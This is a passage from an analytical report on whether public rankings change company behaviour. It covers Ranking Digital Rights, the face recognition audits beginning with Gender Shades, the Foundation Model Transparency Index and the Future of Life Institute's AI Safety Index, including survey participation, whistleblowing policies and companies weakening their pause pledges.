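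There is better evidence that investors use the index. In 2019 just under 50 investors signed a statement asking companies to meet its standards. By 2021, 176 investors, who managed more than $9.2 trillion, had signed a new version. Ranking Digital Rights also began helping investors write resolutions that year.

One of these resolutions asked Meta to assess how its targeted advertising affects human rights. Lydia Kuykendal of Mercy Investment Services, who led the filing, doubted she could have filed it without Ranking Digital Rights. Most of Meta's independent shareholders voted for it, but Mark Zuckerberg held 61% of the votes, so no resolution could pass without his support.

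A scorecard's readers can therefore agree with it and still lack the power to act on it, unlike law school applicants, who could each respond to a ranking by choosing another school.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Public audits of face recognition offer a stronger test, because researchers measured the products themselves and could compare companies named in an audit with companies that weren't. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The software guessed whether a person in a photograph was a man or a woman. The test photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

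In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same error, August 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
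| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, although IBM's software still got about one in six wrong.

A company whose score rises might have improved anyway. Face recognition was getting better across the industry in these years, as researchers built larger datasets and better networks. If that explained all of the named companies' improvement, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. But in August 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were about the same as the named companies' had been at the start. Microsoft also explained publicly how it had changed its training data and testing to make the software work comparably across skin tones.

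The comparison would be stronger if the first audit had covered Amazon and Kairos. Their software might have been worse in 2017 and improved by August 2018 without publicity. The auditors also didn't choose the three companies at random, and a large company with a research laboratory may fix a known fault faster than a small one. With only five companies, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

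A later study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), makes it less likely that the companies had tuned their software to the auditors' photographs. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered, on pictures of 80 celebrities. For gender, the gap in accuracy between the groups on which each product did best and worst was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai.

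Amazon, like the first three companies, improved after being named in an audit. Its software did worst in August 2018, before it had been named. Raji and Buolamwini published their findings in January 2019, and by October Amazon's gap was almost gone. The later test used different photographs, so part of the improvement may come from an easier test. But Clarifai did badly on the same photographs, so the test can't have been easy for every company.

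The celebrity study also measured tasks that the earlier audits hadn't covered. When the software had to guess a person's age to within eight years, the gap was 29.5 points for Microsoft and 29.1 for Amazon. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public.

This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction but doesn't prove that work on gender took effort away from age. Nobody had measured the gap for age before the audits, so it may have been just as large then. Clarifai, which had no earlier audit to respond to, had a smaller gap of 11.2 points, but its age guesses were only slightly better than chance for everyone. The study does show that a product's good result on the audited task was a poor guide to how well it did on other tasks.

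### What changed for users

The Ranking Digital Rights index has mostly tracked changes in disclosure and written policy, and it has probably caused some of them. It is much less certain whether companies follow those policies. Ranking Digital Rights complained in its 2021 investor update that more companies were claiming to respect digital rights but that none offered "adequate evidence of implementation" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ranking Digital Rights publishes Spring 2021 Investor Update*, 2021). GLAAD had the same problem when it scored social media platforms. Its programme director, Jenni Olson, said GLAAD couldn't objectively measure whether they enforced their rules.

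A few changes did reach users. Alibaba gave people new ways to get copies of their personal data. In Lesotho, researchers used the index's method to assess local companies, and Vodacom Lesotho responded by hiring a language expert to translate its terms into Sesotho, the country's main language. Being able to read the terms helps customers, even if the terms stay the same.

Companies have been slower to become transparent about matters involving governments. In 2025, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent still disclosed nothing about government demands to restrict content or hand over user data. Ranking Digital Rights (2026) reports a similar problem in its June edition on telecommunications companies. Telefónica came first with 57%, and MTN rose from sixth to second. But although the average score rose, the companies were less transparent than in 2022 about network shutdowns and government censorship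 demands.

The face recognition audits changed a product, which is a clearer result than a new policy. But more accurate software doesn't necessarily lead to better treatment. Raji and colleagues point out that classifying people by gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the software works as intended, and that companies were selling face recognition to the police. Greater accuracy may reduce false matches but also make surveillance easier.

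IBM went further and stopped developing face recognition. *Two-Face* (2021) counts this as a positive effect of the audits, though it notes that later audits still found disparities in commercial products. But IBM announced its decision in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were probably only one of its reasons.

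## What a rising or falling transparency score shows about AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they publish, much as Ranking Digital Rights does for internet companies. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind chatbots, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford and other universities launched the index in October 2023, and its average score rose sharply and then fell. One of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, hoped that comparing companies would "motivate them to improve their transparency" (quoted in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

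### How companies earn points

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company's score is the number it satisfies for its flagship model. The indicators cover the resources that went into the model, the model itself, and its use after release. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing how much energy the final training run used, whether the amount was huge or very small.

Two researchers score every indicator independently, then discuss disagreements until they settle on a score. In 2025 they initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores. Each company then sees its provisional scores and can contest them or disclose more. Companies had two weeks for this in 2023, but in later editions the exchange lasted longer and included emails and video calls.

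Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the editions differ:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest and lowest | 54 and 12 | 85 and 33 | 95 and 14 |
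| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Developers | Developers for 7, researchers for 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the 2025 edition.

From the start, critics argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*). Nathan Lambert thinks of transparency as openness in good faith. The choice of definition affects which companies look transparent. Only one of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a model's weights are open. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its model, scored 32, while Writer, an American company that keeps its model's weights private,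 scored 72.

### Three reasons a score can change

A company's score can change because the company starts or stops publishing something. It can also change because the company puts more or less effort into finding the relevant documents, wording answers to fit the indicators and arguing over provisional scores. Researchers can change the score too, by altering the indicators, the set of companies or the way they gather information.

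The 2025 edition gives some idea of how much a company's score depends on the effort it puts into its answers. After seeing their provisional scores, companies clarified or added to their answers on 19 indicators on average, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. The indicators and models stayed the same, although a few scores changed because the researchers made their marking more consistent.

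This index scores disclosure itself, unlike one that tries to measure safety, so a company's effort to answer researchers overlaps with the conduct being scored. Some of those answers contained new information. If a company publishes its energy use only because a researcher asked, the public still learns the figure.

### Why scores rose in 2024

In the first edition, researchers searched the internet for what each developer had published. In the second, they asked developers to submit a report covering all 100 indicators. Fourteen agreed, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the 21-point rise.

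Changes in which companies took part explain little of the rest of the increase, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. Some companies had published more in the intervening months, but the 2023 researchers had probably also missed some information. In 2025, Wan and colleagues searched for information on six companies and had an AI agent search too. The agent found relevant material they had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. If the 2023 search was similarly incomplete, some of the apparent improvement in 2024 came from information that was already public in 2023.

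Three companies entered the same model in both editions, so their gains can't reflect any change in how they built it:

| Developer and model | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |

About half of AI21's 75 points came from new information. During the process, the company published its first model card (a standard summary of a model's properties) for Jurassic-2 and disclosed the carbon emissions from training. The other half came from material that was public before the second edition began. AI21 had scored only 25 in 2023, so that material must account for about a dozen points of its gain.

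OpenAI's one new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated content. The company received credit for explaining that it had released a detection tool and then withdrawn it because it was inaccurate.

Some gains also came from developers saying that a practice didn't apply to them. The average score on the indicators about data labour (the people who write or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%, but three developers did well by saying they used no outside labour. Without them, the average was 36%.

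### Why scores fell in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the next results, although it mentioned that the criteria had changed. The average had fallen by 17 points, but most of that came from the change in companies:

| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine that stayed, in 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 |
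| All 13 developers in 2025 | 40.7 |

The nine developers in both editions lost about 6 points on average. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Even the 6-point fall partly reflects a change in who wrote the reports. Anthropic and the French company Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so researchers gathered the information about them instead. These two companies accounted for 42 of the 55 points that the nine companies lost in total. The seven that wrote their own reports in both years fell by less than 2 points on average, from 56.0 to 54.1.

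Companies that submitted reports in 2025 scored 54 on average, and those that didn't scored 25. The effort of preparing a report probably explains much of this gap, because a company can include facts that no outsider could find. But the companies that didn't submit reports also seem to be less open. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something anyone can see, such as a public log of changes to the model. Companies that submitted reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5.

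The indicators also changed, and several became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A few indicators became easier. For example, a company could now name its five largest data sources instead of all of them.

Stricter indicators alone can't explain why companies' scores moved so far apart. IBM scored 64 and Meta 60 in 2024. Both submitted reports again in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and Meta 31. The new questions may have suited IBM better, but a 64-point gap probably also reflects a difference in what the two companies disclosed.

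### What companies stopped disclosing

Nine indicators stayed the same through all three editions, which makes them the fairest basis for comparison. Wan and colleagues discuss how companies' answers on these indicators changed, but don't give an average score for the nine. The answers became longer and more alike, partly because the researchers had started providing examples. Longer answers weren't always more informative, since companies now often explained why they wouldn't disclose something.

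Wan and colleagues also give examples of companies that disclosed less than before:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure provided its computing power | No provider named |
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data, and the computing power, energy and emissions of training | None of these |
| Meta | The type and number of chips used in training | The type, but not the number |
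| Mistral | The model's weights | A model with closed weights |

OpenAI and AI21 are the clearest cases. Both wrote their own reports in both years, so a poor search by the researchers can't explain the missing answers. Mistral's case is weaker evidence. It chose to be scored on an open model in 2024 but submitted no report in 2025, and the researchers scored a closed model, Mistral Medium 3. Part of its 37-point fall may therefore come from the change of model.

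These examples show real losses of public information about companies' flagship models, but not how common such losses were. Companies may also be sharing privately what they no longer publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information this way. If a company gave a figure only to a regulator, the index would count it as undisclosed.

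### Did the index make companies more open?

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency. This is hard to dispute for the new information, because companies wrote the reports at the researchers' request and disclosed some facts in them for the first time. The 2025 edition had a similar effect on disclosure about security. Earlier research had found that, of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House, 11 had published nothing about how they were keeping them. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protected their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with some of these disclosures.

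It is less clear whether being scored made companies more open in general. If it did, developers scored in 2023 should have done better in 2024 than those scored for the first time, as happened with the face recognition companies named in Gender Shades. But the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only about a point less than the other eight. This suggests that asking companies for a report mattered more than having scored them before. The comparison is imperfect because the newcomers could read the published indicators in advance, and four of the six had open models, which tended to score higher.

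AI21 published its training emissions in 2024 but left them out for its next flagship model. This also suggests that developers made some disclosures in response to a request, without making them a regular practice.

Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were. This is rare evidence that buyers care about such a score, though it comes from the companies themselves and doesn't show that buyers switched suppliers.

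The researchers could test their claim by asking a random half of the companies for details on one set of topics and the other half about a different set. A year later, they could check the model cards that companies publish anyway. The index would be the likely cause if companies had become more open mainly about the topics they were asked about, while a law or a general trend would be more likely if they had become equally open about both sets. The next edition will need a comparison like this because an EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

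### Do large companies aim for the middle?

Wan and colleagues noticed that five large developers had middling scores in 2025. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The researchers conjecture that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to be highly transparent.

This is plausible, since finishing last probably attracts more press than rising from sixth to third. The early results partly fit. Amazon had the lowest score in 2023, at 12, and then gained 29 points. But it was still second from last in 2024, and its score then fell by 2 points. It still rose to sixth, mainly because other companies' scores fell and weaker companies joined, although keeping its score nearly level on harder indicators may have taken some work.

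A simpler explanation is that large developers' usual practices would put them near the middle even if they ignored the ranking. They face copyright lawsuits over training data and regard their computing power as a competitive advantage, so they say little about either. OpenAI and Anthropic each got at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources behind their models. But large developers also have staff to write usage policies and safety documents, which earn points elsewhere.

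The researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some companies their provisional rank as well as their provisional scores. If rank matters, a company that learns it is near the bottom should disclose more than a similar company that sees only its score, while one that learns it is in the middle should disclose little more. With 13 companies the results would be noisy, so the test would need several editions. It would also miss companies that avoid a bad rank by not taking part. Microsoft, the Forum's other member at the time, declined to take part in 2025 and got no score.

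### How IBM reached 95

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. IBM satisfied every indicator about the resources behind its model, and it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* attributes the score to the company's priorities and calls transparency a guiding principle of its Granite models from the outset. That may be true, but a principle IBM had from the outset doesn't explain why its score rose 31 points in a year.

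IBM's business model probably helped. It sells mainly to other companies, which may want to know where training data came from before building a product on a model. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. But all four submitted their own reports, so the gap partly reflects effort, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. Selling to businesses also makes some points easier to earn. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point for disclosing which user data it trains on by stating that it doesn't train on customers' prompts.

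IBM also put effort into scoring well on the index. Almost all its answers follow the format of the researchers' examples. IBM (2024) publicised its earlier result, and *IBM Unveils Granite 3.0 AI Models With Focus on Transparency and Safety* reports that programme director Kate Soule said at the launch that IBM aimed to uphold its high rating. The company now advertises its first place to customers in *Granite trust, safety and security*. But its answers contain facts that most developers keep secret, so the score isn't a product of gaming. For instance, IBM disclosed that one of its models had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data.

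IBM may also be open because it spent only $10 million on its model, so it has less to hide from competitors than a company that spends far more. Wan and colleagues found that developers said least about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Writer, which came second, had spent only $7 million to $8 million. If IBM trained a much larger model and still published its costs and data, that would be better evidence that it prioritizes transparency.

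## Have safety grades changed what AI developers do?

The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to make companies safer as well as more open, which is a harder goal than that of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The institute has published four editions since December 2024, and AI developers have changed a good deal in that time. But new laws, lawsuits and campaigners were also pushing them towards many of the same changes.

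### How reviewers arrive at a grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Most of it came from public documents, and the rest from a 35-question survey sent to all nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The Institute doesn't publish each expert's grades.

The six domains count equally towards the overall score, although they contain different numbers of indicators. If reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain the same, each of the four on safety frameworks would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. But reviewers can weight indicators differently, so neither companies nor outsiders can calculate how much a particular change affects a score. This makes it hard to attribute a better grade to anything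 a company did.

Letter grades exaggerate small differences. The Institute appears to round down, so a company needs 2.3 points for a C+ and 2.7 for a B-. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C in the results table, although the accompanying text still lists it as a C+.

### Four editions

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
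|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
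| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The last three companies failed in July 2026. The six companies in all four editions averaged 1.25 at first, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63.

The largest rise in that average came between the first two editions, when the Institute also changed the indicators most. Anthropic gained 0.51 points overall, and at least 0.33 of that came from one domain, information sharing, where it went from a D+ to an A-. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), that domain covered lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, transparency about safety evaluations and a score from Stanford's transparency index. By July 2025, only the item on leaders' statements was much the same. The new items included whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model. Anthropic did well on the new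 items, so its grade would probably have risen a lot even if it had changed nothing.

DeepSeek's scores suggest how far a grade can move without an obvious reason. The company published no safety framework and answered no survey, yet its score rose by 0.65 in December 2025 and fell by 0.55 in July 2026. Changes in the grading may explain part of the rise. The December reviewers received an explanation of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, had joined the panel. But reviewers still had the explanation in July, and Zeng was still on the panel, when the score fell. Meta's score rose by 0.22 in the July edition, less than half the size of either DeepSeek change, so the rise is weak evidence of anything by itself.

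Overall scores are therefore a poor way to tell whether the index works. It is more useful to check when companies did specific things the Institute asked for.

### Whistleblowing policies

On 17 July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, two months before the Institute first graded developers, after a scandal over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. A year after the Institute's advice, only Anthropic had even partly followed it.

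Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, shortly after that month's grades came out. The grades can't have prompted the decision, because Anthropic had already written in its survey reply, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), that it expected to "share more publicly in the near future". The advice from July could have influenced the decision, as could the survey's question about why companies with a private policy keep it private.

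However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had begun a campaign for the same change in July 2025. More than 35 people and groups signed up. Its appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the Institute's findings, and AIWI helped the Institute assess companies' policies. The index may have helped even if the campaign persuaded Anthropic, but it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

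California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, is another possible reason Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, about two weeks after the policy was published, and Anthropic had endorsed it in September. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) nevertheless describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. SB 53 requires developers to give staff a way to report certain dangers anonymously and to tell them about their protections, but not to publish the policy. It therefore better explains why Anthropic would have put its procedures in order than why it published them. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to explaining publication. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator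 Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the code gives publishing the policy as one example of a healthy risk culture.

The document also covers less than the Institute had asked for. It deals with breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and leaves other misconduct to policies that weren't public.

SB 53 is a better explanation for why OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. The new policy names the law and links to the California Attorney General's page for whistleblowers. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that it at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving them. OpenAI also had little to gain on the index's whistleblowing transparency item, since it was already the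 only graded company with a full public policy.

Other companies resisted. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, though AIWI didn't name it. Meta and Google DeepMind had given the Institute some details of their policies by July 2026 but hadn't published them in full. Reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. This looks like decoupling, though the dispute may have involved a different part of Meta from the one that wrote the policy.

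### Safety frameworks and the law

More companies now have safety frameworks. When the first edition came out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published one. Meta and xAI had published theirs by the end of 2025. All five have since updated their frameworks, and reviewers found them more complete.

The index is probably not the main reason companies have written safety frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the first grades. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. Seven of them, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had never received a grade from the Institute.

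Grades also didn't lead companies to publish safety frameworks where other pressure was weak. Z.ai promised to publish one when it signed the Seoul commitments, and the Institute has graded the company in every edition. In July 2025 the Institute advised Z.ai to keep that promise, but a year later it still hadn't. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no framework either.

The legal duties overlap with much of what the index scores. These dates come mainly from a summary by METR (2026):

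| Date | What happened | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Safety frameworks |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose AI models began | Testing, security and incident reports; the Code of Practice adds frameworks and internal governance |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 took effect in California | Public frameworks, a public report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
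| 2 August 2026 | EU regulators could start enforcing those duties | As above |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit rules take effect | Yearly independent audits of whether developers follow their procedures |

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to publish a framework or breaks its own can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is a more concrete threat than a low grade. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. The name and date suggest that Anthropic wrote it to comply with SB 53.

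The New York and Illinois laws can't explain changes before July 2026 as easily, because neither was in force then, though companies may have prepared for them early. Companies that signed the EU's Code must give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risks. An index based on public documents could therefore fail to credit a company that had complied with the Code.

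A change of leadership might also explain Meta's fuller framework. Reviewers noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after the change, and the new managers might have written the framework even if the company had not received a D.

### What companies did when no law required it

No law requires companies to answer the Institute's survey, so their replies are the clearest sign that the index affects them.

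| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Pointed to public documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Pointed to public documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Pointed to public documents | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
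| Mistral | – | – | – | No |

Four companies that gave no substantive answers to the Institute's survey in 2024 had started giving them by 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the replies showed companies cared. No company seems to have publicly confirmed that the survey affected its internal discussions. The survey had also become less work to answer, because the Institute cut it from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition.

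In the Institute's press release for the third edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called it a win for transparency that five companies had taken part for the first time. But only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, since the other three had replied in July.

In 2026 xAI stopped answering the survey, and its score fell by 0.52. Its largest drops were in governance (from a D to an F) and information sharing (from a C to a D), the domains where survey answers matter most. In the previous survey, xAI had said that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Part of the fall may therefore have happened because reviewers knew less about the company. But they also had other complaints, including that xAI showed no evidence of a meaningful safety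 team.

Answering a survey takes a company little effort compared with changing how it tests or trains its models. There is less evidence that the index has changed expensive practices that the law doesn't require. In July 2025 Anthropic was the only company that had run a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack. A year later, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model that the Institute assessed. Companies may have relied on trials of earlier models, but the practice did not spread, even though reviewers had praised Anthropic for it and the index had a separate indicator for it.

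Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities have barely improved either. The Institute grades these plans as a separate domain, which it says the leading regulations don't explicitly address, and it has repeatedly urged every company to publish one. Anthropic got a D+ in both December 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI rose from a D- to a D+, Google DeepMind stayed at a D, and every other company got an F. This may partly be because nobody knows how to write a convincing plan, and grading companies doesn't solve that problem.

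Testing by outsiders lies somewhere between these cases. Reviewers found in 2026 that Meta had run more internal and external evaluations than before. But SB 53 had just begun to require large developers to publish a report on their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators with each new model. The Code of Practice also recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

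The index did bring some facts about testing to wider attention. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". Reviewers criticised OpenAI for the delay, although no other company had explained how its external tests related to internal use.

Incidents and lawsuits can also push companies to act. In December 2025 the Institute advised OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis among users, and to treat alleged victims less like adversaries. By then the family of Adam Raine, a user who had died by suicide, was suing the company. If OpenAI strengthens its safeguards for vulnerable users, it will more likely be to avoid damages and bad publicity from such cases than to improve its grade.

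### Companies weakened their pledges while being graded

In July 2026 reviewers described how four companies had weakened their pledges to pause development near a danger threshold:

- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did.
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved less cautiously.
- Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
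- Meta had also moved back from its earlier commitments.

Yet most of these companies' grades for safety frameworks went up over the same period:

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic's average grade in that domain rose to a B- in the same edition. A framework can improve in other ways, and reviewers thought Anthropic's was the most detailed. They also credited the company for naming a responsible officer and committing to outside reviews. But someone who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

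The choice of indicators may have contributed. In the first edition, "conditional pauses" was one of eight indicators for safety frameworks. Since July 2025 the domain has had four broader indicators, none specifically about pausing. A company that weakens its pledge to pause can now lose marks only if reviewers choose to count this under another indicator.

There is little reason to think the index caused the retreat. The new wording refers to competitors, which suggests that companies feared falling behind rivals that would not stop. Anthropic has also said that it had trouble determining when a model had crossed a threshold, according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

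SB 53 may also have had an effect. It penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. But Anthropic had already published a separate framework to comply with the law, so its pledge to pause may not have been legally binding.

The retreat is still evidence of how strong the index's influence is. All four companies gave up part of a promise that the Institute valued highly, where reviewers who were about to grade them could see it. The grades might have prevented a larger retreat. One way to check would be to see whether Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which have frameworks but no grades, weakened theirs more.

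### What the index rewards

Some indicators reward companies for cooperating with the Future of Life Institute or agreeing with it. In the first edition, a company that ignored the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, or about 0.05 points overall. The Institute said the penalty encouraged participation and recognised the value of being open. Survey participation has since become an ordinary indicator. Its effect on the total is small but could decide a letter grade, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points in July 2026.

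The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend, because the Institute publishes the answers and outsiders can use them. The indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the Institute backed, is harder to defend. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could take great care over its models and still oppose such a ban. The Institute presents endorsement as a voluntary commitment, like signing the Code of Practice, but the indicator measures a company's position on policy more than its conduct.

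In choosing which companies to grade for 2026, the Institute considered Arena's rankings on 11 April, whether companies were still investing in leading models, and whether North America, Europe and Asia were each represented. DeepSeek had fallen out of Arena's top group, but the Institute kept it for one more edition. Under these criteria, a careless developer may escape a safety grade if its models do badly with Arena's voters. This matters less if weaker models are also less dangerous, as the Institute presumably assumes.

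Its reliance on public evidence is a larger problem. Reviewers often can't tell whether a company does little to reduce a risk or does a lot but discloses little, so the Institute chose indicators for which it could find public differences between companies. This favours work that companies can document, although no study has measured whether any company moved staff to it from other safety work.

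Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Its customers can adapt a model and add whatever safety controls they need, and Mistral argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is fair for an indicator such as protection against fine-tuning, since anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. But Mistral also didn't publish a safety framework or answer the survey, both of which it could have done while releasing weights.

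Axios also noted that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel with different views might have graded every company higher, or put less emphasis on plans for superintelligence. It would be less likely to reverse the order of Anthropic and DeepSeek, for example, because the gap between their documentation is so large. The Institute acknowledges that its approach is Western-centric and may disadvantage Chinese companies, which operate under different rules and publish fewer voluntary commitments.

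### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

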